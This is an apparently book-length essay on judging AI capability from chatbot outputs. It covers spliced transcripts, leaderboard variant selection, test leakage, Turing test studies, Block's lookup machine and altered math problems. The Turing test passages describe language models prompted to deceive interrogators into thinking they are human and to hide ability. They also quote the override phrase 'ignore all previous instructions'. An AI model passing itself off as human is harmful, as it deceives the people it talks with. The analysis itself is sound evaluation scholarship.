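In September 2020 the *Guardian* ran an opinion piece generated by GPT-3 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) drew attention to the editor's note. The newspaper had supplied an introduction and asked for about 500 words on why people have nothing to fear from AI. GPT-3 produced eight essays, and the editors took "the best parts of each". They said they could have run any one of the essays whole, and that the piece took less time to edit than many written by humans. They had not released the eight originals on the day of publication.

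Laura Smith reported in California Magazine that Liam Porr, the student who ran GPT-3 for the newspaper, later said all the content came from the model's output, "but not verbatim". Daniel Leufer, a fellow at Mozilla, said he would have liked to see the eight essays. A writer at New York University's ITP programme asked why the newspaper didn't publish one of the essays if it could have published any of them.

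An essay is much weaker evidence of a strong system if an editor splices it from the best parts of several essays than if she picks it whole. Suppose each essay has six independent paragraphs, each good with probability 0.5 for a strong system and 0.2 for a weak one, as before. A single essay with six good paragraphs is 2.5⁶, or 244, times as likely to come from the strong system as from the weak one. If the editor generates eight essays and finds one that is good throughout, the ratio is still about 230, because a weak system would almost never produce such an essay. But if she takes the best of the eight openings, then the best of the eight second paragraphs and so on, a weak system will give her six good paragraphs a third of the time, and a strong one nearly always. The ratio falls to about 3. A long text usually impresses because it stays good throughout, and a spliced text doesn't show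 that the system can do this.

The best-known chatbot transcript of 2022 was also a composite. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had become convinced that the company's conversational system LaMDA was sentient, and he and an unnamed collaborator wrote up an interview with it to persuade their colleagues. Sentience is different from general AI, but readers took LaMDA's fluency as a sign of how far AI had come. *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) explains in a closing section on methods that the interview combines nine conversations, four held on 28 March and five on 30 March. Lemoine and his collaborator shortened the conversations, sometimes reordered the exchanges, and reworded some of their own prompts, which they marked as edited. They did not reword LaMDA's replies, but they joined some that it had given after being told to continue.

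Some of the questions were leading. Early on, Lemoine tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. A model trained to produce plausible replies is likely to agree, whether or not it is sentient. The document also acknowledges that LaMDA's personality could vary between conversations and that the edited interview leaves out this variation, which readers would need to see to judge how LaMDA usually behaves.

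Lemoine and his collaborator did link to the raw transcripts, for colleagues with access. In Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient*, a Google spokesman replied that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that the company knew of nobody else who made such claims. This suggests that Lemoine's reaction was unusual, but it is weaker evidence that his transcripts were, since his colleagues may have read similar replies and drawn a different conclusion.

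### Which model the developer publishes

Selection can also happen before any user sees the chatbot. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, is a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, then, leaving ties aside,

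P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the votes. Companies advertise their position on the resulting leaderboard, and journalists report it.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected a random sample of contests between January and March 2025 to look for models that had not been announced. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of variants they withdrew. A developer could therefore test many and release the best, and the highest of several noisy scores is on average too high:

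E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

Here β̂ₖ is the measured score of variant k, and E stands for the average over repeated tests.

Singh and colleagues tested how much this matters by entering the same small model twice without telling the operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also ran simulations, but the paper is inconsistent about the results. It gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The team acknowledges that most of its members worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the Arena.

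In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores the researchers picked arbitrarily. By LMArena's own analysis, choosing among 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, an advantage that disappears as new votes come in. The scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so they were not evidence of a real difference. LMArena adds that any developer could test privately under a policy it published in March 2024.

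LMArena is right about the margins of error, but a developer who picks the highest score is exploiting differences due to chance. If the margins of about 21 points are 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 21 points too high on average. That is far below 100, and it is compatible with LMArena's figure because errors shrink as votes accumulate. LMArena first answered the paper by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison complained that this did not address how the company chose that model.

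New votes remove the luck from a score, but a company that tries 27 genuinely different variants and releases the favourite will still have a model that people like better. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. But someone who is impressed by the released chatbot is talking to a model that was selected for pleasing people like her. Even a conversation she picks at random is therefore more likely to impress her, whether or not the system has the capacity she thinks she sees. Singh and colleagues also point out that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one she is using.

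### Questions the model has already seen

Gates specified that the model should not be trained for his biology exam, but for most tests an outsider can't check whether the questions and answers were in the training text.

Even a small chance of a leak can make a perfect score almost worthless as evidence. Ten successes in ten have a ratio of about 9,500 if the questions are new and the trials independent. If there is a 10 percent chance that the whole test leaked, and a model that has seen it gets everything right, the ratio drops to about 1.01, because a leak is a far more probable explanation of ten out of ten than a capacity that succeeds half the time. Seven out of ten keeps its ratio of 149, since on this assumption a model that had seen the answers would not have missed three. Real memorization is patchier, so a leak can also produce a middling score.

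Training on similar questions is harder to call cheating, but it has some of the same effect. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena rightly replied that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show how far a model would rise on the Arena itself. Still, someone who saw only the ArenaHard scores would have wrongly thought the model had become much more capable in general.

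### Which tests people cite

People also select the tests used to measure models. Sceptics of near-term general AI complain that developers build benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) mainly to compare language models with one another, so they have little reason to build one on which every model keeps scoring zero. Designers also prefer tasks that software can mark automatically. If people keep only the tests on which models improve, the remaining charts will all slope upwards, whether or not general ability is improving.

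ARC-AGI-2 has the opposite bias. Its designers released it in March 2025 as a set of grid puzzles that were easy for people and very hard for the models of the time. That April, a sceptic on an internet forum listed seven OpenAI models from GPT-2 to o3-mini, gave each a score of 0.0 percent, and argued that a chart of these scores would be mostly a flat line, which did not look like rapid progress towards general AI. Another forum member objected that o3-mini had scored 1.5 percent and GPT-4.5 0.8 percent, and that most of the listed models did not reason step by step before answering. He suggested that scores might jump within a generation or two, and by July 2026 they had passed 90 percent.

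The zeros were weak evidence from the start. If designers choose puzzles that current models fail, those models will score badly whether progress is fast or slow. The older models' scores add little, because older models usually fail the puzzles that the newest model fails. The later scores are more informative, because nobody knew them when choosing the puzzles. The sceptic had also said in advance that a high score within the next few years would show some progress towards general AI, that several years of low scores would show slow progress, and that even 100 percent would not show that a system was a general AI. By those criteria, the result counts against the sceptic's view of the pace of progress but leaves open how much remains to be done.

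Two selection effects remain. Once ARC-AGI-2 was public, developers could work specifically on its kind of puzzle, so scores may have risen faster than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The test is also an appealing example now because its scores rose. A fair assessment would consider all the tests that looked hopeless in early 2025, including any that still do.

### Remedies and their limits

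The most direct remedy is to publish every output. The *Guardian* could have put its eight GPT-3 essays on a web page so that readers could judge the model by all of them. With a complete record, it also doesn't matter when the tester stopped. Seven successes and three failures have a ratio of 149 whether the tester planned ten conversations or stopped after the seventh success. Singh and colleagues want Arena to apply the same principle to scores by making every variant's result permanently public and limiting each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena offered a weaker measure. If a developer tests more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score will be labelled "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in.

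Publishing a full record doesn't help if the record itself was selected. If a hundred people each try ten conversations, the one with the best ten may be the only one who posts them. Registering the test in advance, as some researchers have done for the Turing test, solves part of this problem. The tester announces the questions, the number of attempts and the standard of success before seeing any answers. Knuth did something similar by writing his 20 questions before seeing any replies. He could still have chosen questions he expected ChatGPT to fail, so a registered test also needs some reason to think its questions are typical of what one wants to know. A private user can get much of the benefit by deciding beforehand what to ask and counting every attempt.

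Keeping test questions secret protects against leaks, but outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes, and developers can still train on questions of the same type. The questions are also hard to keep secret. Singh and colleagues note that a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt Arena sends to it. Such a developer also receives the questions of any other examiner who tests the model over the internet. The examiner must then either trust the developer not to use the questions or write new ones for each model. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes it difficult to tell how much of a change in scores is due to the models.

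## What passing a Turing test shows

A Turing test avoids several of these problems. Interrogators make up their questions on the spot, so developers can't train a model on the answers. Researchers can also leave little room for selective reporting by registering their design in advance and publishing every transcript, as the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) did in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They first released their results in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper, with an additional experiment, in May 2026. Interrogators picked one language model as the human more often than they picked the real person.

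### The three-party experiment

In each round, an interrogator exchanged text messages with two "witnesses" at once, a person and a machine, on a split screen that looked like a messaging app. The interrogator knew that exactly one of them was human, and he or she had up to five minutes to decide which. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, with no feedback between rounds. That gave 1,023 usable games. The main hypothesis, registered beforehand, was that interrogators would do no better than chance against the best-prompted models.

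The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a 1960s program, running its DOCTOR script. Every language model received a prompt that described the game, summarised recent news and instructed it to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were also given the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. They tested these choices in new games, so any luck that helped them in the exploratory study does not inflate the scores below.

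The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. Random guessing would produce a rate of 50 percent. The intervals are based on the win and loss counts in the paper.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 67–78% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 50–62% |
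| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 30–47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 28–44% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17–31% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 15–30% |

Jones and Bergen say a model passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50 percent. This rule is easier to satisfy with a small sample. GPT-4.5 without a persona won only 42 percent of its 76 games on Prolific, which was not significantly below half. They included ELIZA to check whether interrogators were just guessing, and its win rate was well below half in both groups. GPT-4.5 with the persona met a much stricter standard by winning significantly more than 50 percent of its games in both groups.

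A score of 73 percent is odd for a test of whether people can tell a machine from a person. If interrogators had noticed no difference between GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses, they would have chosen it as the human about half the time. They evidently responded to a difference, but took it as a sign of being human. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, which a machine may fit better than an actual person does.

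### What the interrogators went by

Turing imagined interrogators asking about mathematics, chess and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games. They made small talk in 61 percent, and in half they asked about things like opinions, emotions and experiences. In 19 percent they asked outright whether the witness was human.

The interrogators' most common reasons for their verdicts concerned style, such as a typing error (27 percent). Another 23 percent concerned how the conversation flowed. Many interrogators could say only that an answer felt right. Those who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions were the most accurate, but few tried this, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because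 the models' training text contains so much about them.

One of the most reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something. A model that answers every question correctly therefore reveals that it is a machine, so to pass, it must hide some of the ability a forecaster wants to learn about.

People who only read a transcript are even worse placed to judge than the people asking the questions, because they can't follow up on a suspicious answer. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) reports that a separate group who read conversations from an earlier Turing test found GPT-4 more human than the human witnesses.

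### ELIZA, GPT-4o and the persona

ELIZA follows a simple script, while GPT-4o can write working programs and explain a biology exam. Yet interrogators picked ELIZA as the human in 23 percent of games and GPT-4o in 21 percent. Knowing only that one of the two won a round is almost no evidence of which it was, because the likelihood ratio is about 1.1 in ELIZA's favour.

Some of ELIZA's wins probably came from inattentive interrogators, but others came from people who had thought about their choice. Jones and Bergen quote one who chose ELIZA because "I don't think AI would be so rude", and another who noticed sarcasm. Those interrogators expected a machine to behave like a modern assistant, which ELIZA doesn't. GPT-4o's training to be helpful and polite may well have counted against it.

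The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36 to 73 percent, without changing anything the model had learned. The contrast is even larger for GPT-4o, which won 21 percent of games without a persona. In the published version of an earlier study, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) gave the same model a persona and had undergraduates talk to one witness at a time. The students judged it human in 77 percent of games, against 71 percent for real people. The persona may not account for the whole gap between 21 and 77 percent, because the two studies used different formats.

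Jones and Bergen think a model that needs such coaching still passes. They argue that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that ELIZA's behaviour also comes from rules that a person wrote. Developers could train the persona into a model so that it needed no prompt. GPT-4.5 had the capacity to pass for human, but the plain prompt didn't bring it out. Bergen suggested in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less good at working out how to do so. Working that out seems closer to general intelligence, and in this experiment people did it for the models.

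Jones and Bergen also argue that a model can't pass the test with simple tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than half the people it competes with. That would be more persuasive if those people had received the same coaching as the model. GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, and Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the human witnesses might have matched it if somebody had told them to do the same.

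### Eugene Goostman and the pass mark

A persona had also helped an earlier chatbot, Eugene Goostman, to a famous "pass". Its developers had modelled it on a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges an excuse for its limited conversation. The organisers of a 2014 event marking 60 years since Turing's death announced that it had passed the test. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that the announcement treated Turing's 70 percent prediction as a pass mark, by which a machine passes if it fools 30 percent of its judges. Turing was forecasting how well machines would do and did not set that pass mark.

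Whether a chatbot passes depends heavily on the pass mark. If the mark had been 30 percent, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa without a persona would both have passed Jones and Bergen's test, and ELIZA would have missed by three percentage points among the Prolific participants. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest held from 1991 to 2019, offered a silver medal for fooling half the judges but never awarded it.

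Jones and Bergen's own earlier studies used a threshold of 50 percent, but with one witness at a time. In the first, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), visitors to a public website judged GPT-4 human in 49.7 percent of games with its best prompt. ELIZA scored 22 percent, GPT-3.5 scored 20 percent and real people scored 66 percent. The second, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), was a controlled study with 500 participants. It used an adapted version of the first study's best prompt, which told the model to be young, not very knowledgeable and bad at maths. Temtsin and colleagues see a resemblance between this persona and Eugene Goostman. GPT-4 now scored 54 percent, with an interval of 44 to 63, and ELIZA again scored 22 percent, with an interval of 15 to 31. GPT-3.5, which had done worse than ELIZA a year earlier,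 reached 50 percent. The prompt, the participants and possibly the version of the model had changed, but it is hard to believe that GPT-3.5 had become so much more intelligent.

People scored 67 percent in that study, significantly more than GPT-4, so GPT-4 passed if the standard is chance but not if it is human performance. When interrogators see only one witness, the score also depends on how suspicious they are in general, since someone who trusts everyone will call every machine human. The three-party result is better evidence because interrogators had to choose which of two witnesses was human.

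### Longer tests and better judges

Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment to test part of a common objection, which is that five minutes with an untrained judge is too easy and a pass counts only if a machine can survive a long examination by experts. In this experiment, 205 Prolific participants played 396 games lasting exactly 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Both language models passed again with the persona, GPT-5 winning 59 percent of its games and LLaMa 56 percent, while ELIZA dropped to 17 percent.

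Tripling the time may still have helped the interrogators somewhat. The best comparison is LLaMa, which was tested at both lengths with the same persona and participants from the same website. It was judged human 65 percent of the time in five-minute games and 56 percent in 15-minute games. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine, so this is only weak evidence. Within the 15-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which had people distinguish human group discussions from ones written by language models, also found no significant effect of length.

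Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit and got a very different result. They ran 37 games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with the interrogator in one room and the human witness in another, and interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of them. The median game took about 12 minutes. They also ran the game that Turing used to introduce his idea, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Turing had asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as they are in that game. Interrogators were right in only 16 of its 37 rounds, so GPT-4-Turbo failed badly by this standard.

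Temtsin and colleagues suggest that other researchers' models may have passed because of short time limits. Their own data give this little support. The length of a game had no significant effect on interrogators' accuracy, though an effect would have been hard to detect with only one mistake in 37 games, and interrogators were right in all four games that ended within five minutes. The difference in prompts is at least as good an explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to play a Canterbury student but to "answer in formal language", almost the opposite of Jones and Bergen's slangy teenager. It may also have mattered that the model was older than GPT-4.5 and that its interrogators belonged to the university it claimed to attend.

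In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) tested the same model under two sets of conditions. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, has about 1/400 as many parameters as the LLaMa in Jones and Bergen's study. In the easy version, people chatted with a single partner for two minutes. In the harder one, they had five minutes with a person and the model side by side, and had to pass a quiz on the instructions. They earned a bonus if they were right, and so did the human witness, who therefore had a reason to help them.

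| Llama 3.2 1B | Correct in the easy test | Correct in the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Without a persona | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| With a persona | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

Several things changed at once, so the experiment can't show whether time, money or the second witness made the difference. It does show that passing the easy version means little, since one of the smallest language models in use passed it. Rahimov and colleagues also criticise Jones and Bergen for paying no bonus and for having the same people act as both interrogators and witnesses, which may have confused the participants. They note that Jones and Bergen's participants failed to identify even ELIZA as a machine about a quarter of the time.

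There is weaker evidence on whether experts make better judges. People who said they knew more about language models were better at spotting them in Jones and Bergen's 2023 study, but not in the 2024 study, and not consistently in the three-party experiments. Self-rated knowledge isn't the same as expertise, though, and none of these studies recruited a panel of specialists. Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer science and philosophy students from their machine game because Turing had said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines. Their amateur judges caught GPT-4-Turbo almost every time. Results clearly depend in some way on who the judges are. LLaMa with the persona won 65 percent of its games on Prolific but only 45 percent among undergraduates, who could ask each other about campus lunch spots and did better with nearly every kind of question.

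Passing a test that lasted several hours and was judged by well-paid experts would be much stronger evidence than any result so far, because few weak systems could do it. Failing would be much weaker evidence, because an expert might recognise even a highly capable system by its response to typed nonsense, or because it knew the answer to every question. Anyone who insists on the harder test should therefore not treat a failure as proof that general AI is far away.

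### How far a pass should move a forecast

One reason to take a pass seriously is that people had long expected it to be difficult. Turing guessed in 1952 that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass, as Temtsin and colleagues recall, and no program won a silver medal in nearly three decades of Loebner contests. The test is also harder to prepare for than a fixed set of questions, because the interrogator can follow up on anything. Leaving aside the philosophical objection that a machine could pass by looking up stored replies, a system that talks convincingly with hundreds of strangers can do something no machine could do in 2010.

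In *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They begin with the March 2025 Turing test result but don't rest their case on it. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they set out three tiers of evidence, and "Turing-test level" is the lowest. The second tier includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields.

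Suppose that in 2015 a woman gives general AI a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2036. She thinks a machine has a 60 percent chance of passing a five-minute Turing test within ten years if general AI will arrive by 2036, and a 20 percent chance if it won't. (These numbers are invented.) If all she learns in 2025 is that a machine has passed, she should raise her forecast for general AI to 56 percent. If she also learns that the same model fails without a persona and that interrogators mostly made small talk, she should consider how likely a pass of that kind was. If she thinks it had a 30 percent chance with general AI on the way and a 25 percent chance without it, she should raise her forecast only to 34 percent. Much of what she has learned is that the test was easier to pass without general intelligence than she had thought.

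She can't use later scores to measure how fast AI is improving either. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.5 but won 59 percent of its games on Prolific, compared with 76 percent for GPT-4.5. The longer games may account for some of the drop, and interrogators may have learned what to look for. People's idea of how a machine talks changes as they get used to chatbots, so a model that passes one year could fail the next without becoming less capable. Some forecasting questions about general AI include a Turing test among their conditions, so their answers may depend on the judges' experience with chatbots as well as on the machine.

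## From good answers to underlying capacity

After seeing a chatbot do well in nearly all of a fair sample of its conversations, a forecaster still has to determine what it can do, including with questions nobody has asked it. In principle, a system could answer every question sensibly without working anything out. The philosopher Ned Block described such a system in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

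### Block's machine

Block starts with the very large but finite set of all strings of sentences that people could type in an hour. A large team of programmers keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible. To make the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. The machine only searches the list. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types out the next line. After the interrogator answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up.

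This machine would pass any hour-long Turing test. It also has the capacity to pass, since it holds a reply to every remark the interrogator might have made. Yet according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess.

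Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He would call Martians intelligent if they wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, even if their brains turned out to process information quite differently from ours. But he thinks some processes, such as looking up a stored reply, don't count as intelligent.

Block also raises the obvious objection that his machine would be too large. He takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, guesses that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's test. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. This is a fair reply to someone who defines intelligence as the ability to converse,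 but it doesn't show how a real chatbot produces its answers.

### Why the table can't exist

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he asks how long a test it could pass if it had to fit in the physical universe.

Suppose an interrogator types 100 words during a test, with ten choices for each word. That allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations. The machine's replies don't add to this number because the table fixes them. Shieber cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe can store about 10⁹⁰ bits. Even if each reply took only one bit, a table that filled the universe would cover only one conversation in ten billion.

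Other estimates of the universe's storage are larger. Lloyd's figure rises to 10¹²⁰ if it includes gravity, and Shieber's deliberately generous limit is 10²⁰⁰. With ten choices per word, the interrogator would need 120 or 200 words to reach them. Shieber assumes five bits of information per English word, equivalent to 32 choices, so he needs only about 140 words to exceed his limit, less than a minute of speech. If he had underestimated the universe's storage by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, about 800 words would still be enough.

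His later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), tightens the limit by taking into account that signals can't cross the table faster than light. A table the size of the universe would take billions of years to return an answer. In the accompanying calculations, Shieber puts the longest test such a machine could pass at about 37 seconds without this restriction and 27 seconds with it. For a machine one mile in radius that stores a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds.

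A machine that has passed a test might still be using a much smaller table, since it only needed replies to the questions it was asked. Shieber addresses this with an idea from computer science, the interactive proof. Suppose Peter claims that two large networks have different structures, and Victoria can't check this. She secretly picks one network, scrambles the labels on its points and asks him which one it was. He can always tell if the structures are different, but if they are the same he has to guess, and his chance of being right k times in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ. After enough correct answers, Victoria can be almost certain that his claim is true without seeing a proof, because he couldn't predict her choices.

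In the same way, an interrogator who picks questions at random can draw conclusions about questions she never asked. Suppose a machine responds sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. The chance that it will nevertheless do so in more than three-quarters of k randomly chosen ones is at most

e^(−k/16)

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that passes therefore almost certainly has a general capacity for sensible conversation, and no table that provided such a capacity would fit in the universe.

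The proof's weak point is its assumption that questions are chosen at random. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, which is much more predictable than a random draw from everything a person could type. The proof also convinces only the person who picks the questions. Shieber calls a demonstration "cooked" if the questioner keeps to a line of conversation that she knows the program can handle, and someone reading the transcript can't tell whether she did.

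No chatbot has storage close to that of the universe. A language model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which at Shieber's five bits per word is one bit for each possible message of about nine words. So a chatbot that talks sensibly for five minutes on subjects the user chooses isn't reading its replies from a complete table. But a system can be compact because it has general methods for solving problems, or because it has shortcuts that work on the questions people usually ask. ELIZA took about 200 lines of code and needed no table. Block himself suggested that a machine could match an ordinary, distractible person by combining a fairly small set of stored conversations with "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and says that some other argument against the test might succeed.

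### Three explanations of a right answer

A right answer has at least three possible explanations. The system may have the capacity the question was meant to test, it may be recalling the answer from similar text (a leaked exam is the extreme case), or it may be using a shortcut. The answer is evidence for the capacity only if recall or a shortcut would have been less likely to produce it.

Take a school problem: Maya picks 12 apples on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday, so how many does she pick altogether? The answer is 36. A system might work this out or recall the 36 from a worksheet. Or it might have picked up a rule that when a problem contains a number and the word "twice", it should double the number and add the two together. To find out which, change the question:

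| Version | Capacity | Recall | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 17 on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday | 51 | 36 | 51 |
| 12 on Monday, which is twice as many as on Tuesday | **18** | 36 | 36 |

The original question can't separate the explanations at all. Suppose a teacher gives each a probability of one third. She thinks a system with the capacity will get the 17-apple version right with probability 0.95, a system using the shortcut with probability 0.9, and one relying on recall with probability 0.1. If it answers 51, recall drops to 5 percent, but the capacity (49 percent) and the shortcut (46 percent) are still nearly level. Now she reverses the relation between the days. A system with the capacity has a 0.9 chance of getting this right, and the others have 0.1. If it answers 18, the probability that it has the capacity rises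 to 90 percent. If it answers 36, the shortcut rises to about 80 percent. (All the probabilities are invented.)

The wrong answers are informative because each explanation predicts a particular mistake. An altered question that is just harder would be less useful, because a system might fail it for any reason.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues discuss a real example in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on his injured son because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models reliably gave this answer, but they also gave it when users changed the riddle so that the mother had died or the surgeon was explicitly male. Their success on the original riddle was therefore poor evidence that they could reason. But their mistakes don't show that they couldn't, because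 people make similar ones. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, even though they know it was Noah.

It is also unclear how different a new question has to be. If a model has seen a problem in training and the tester changes only the names, the model has arguably still seen the question. But a problem unlike anything in the training text would be unfair to people too, since their scores also depend on practice and on how the tester words the question. Grzankowski and colleagues think anyone who denies that a model has a capacity on these grounds should be able to say how much novelty they require.

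### Experiments with altered questions

Researchers have been altering mathematics problems in this way for years. The best-known study, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), turned problems from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, into templates and filled them with new values. It reported that scores fell consistently across 25 language models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Many sceptics took this as proof that good scores came from memorizing problems.

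Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez challenge this reading in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026). They retested 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change under the original prompt format. They also found that the altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals, which *GSM-Symbolic* had denied. The share of numbers below a given size differs between the two sets by up to 12 percentage points.

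The larger numbers matter because people make more mistakes with them too. A model that adds 12 and 24 correctly but gets 1,247 and 2,494 wrong may be weak at arithmetic without having memorized anything. Długosz and colleagues found different problems among the eight models that changed. Some models struggled to track which value belonged to which quantity, some with arithmetic, and some with doing two things at once. The other twelve may have changed too little for the test to detect, so they weren't necessarily unaffected. Still, the study shows that "language models only memorize" was too strong a conclusion from the original experiment.

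Another trap is to alter only the problems that a model has already solved. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) gives models new versions of problems that they, or the model used to build the test, had already solved. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of GSM8K problems in which the second version has new names or a different number format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5", and counts a "flip" whenever a model gets the original right and the altered version wrong. But a model with an 80 percent chance of solving any version of a problem, whatever the names or number format, would still flip on 16 percent of pairs (0.8 × 0.2). On another 16 percent, it would get the original wrong and the altered version right. Flips are evidence of fragility only if they outnumber the changes in the other direction.

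The evidence on newer models is more favourable. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) uses 13 fixed rules to scramble the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. It reports that the frontier models among the eight it tested were largely unaffected, except that Claude refused many of the scrambled prompts. Open-weight models did much worse. Their accuracy fell by up to 54 percent on average across the 13 rules, and by up to 100 percent on some of them.

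The frontier models evidently didn't depend on the exact wording of the problems. But scrambling the text doesn't change the answer, so a model that recognized a published problem despite the scrambling could still have recalled its answer. Ruling this out requires changing the problem so that the old answer is wrong, as in the last two versions of the apple question. The open-weight models' failures are ambiguous too, since a model that can't read a scrambled problem may be able to solve it in plain text.

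*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) changes the task instead of the wording. People who can define a concept can usually use it, which is why exams ask for definitions. The study tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time, but often failed to apply the ones they had defined correctly. The paper calls the rate of these failures the "potemkin rate", after the fake villages of Russian legend. It was high for every model and in every subject.

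Definitions are common in the text that models learn from, so a model can get them right by recall. If it defines nearly everything correctly, including many concepts that it misapplies, a correct definition is little evidence that it can apply the concept, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The study also tried a stricter standard, which credited a model with understanding a concept only if it could both define the concept and answer several questions about applying it. A user can do the same by asking a chatbot to sort ten new examples instead of asking what a term means. The models tested included GPT-4o, which is now more than two years old, so the study's rates shouldn't be used to judge the chatbots of late 2026.

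### Evidence from inside the model

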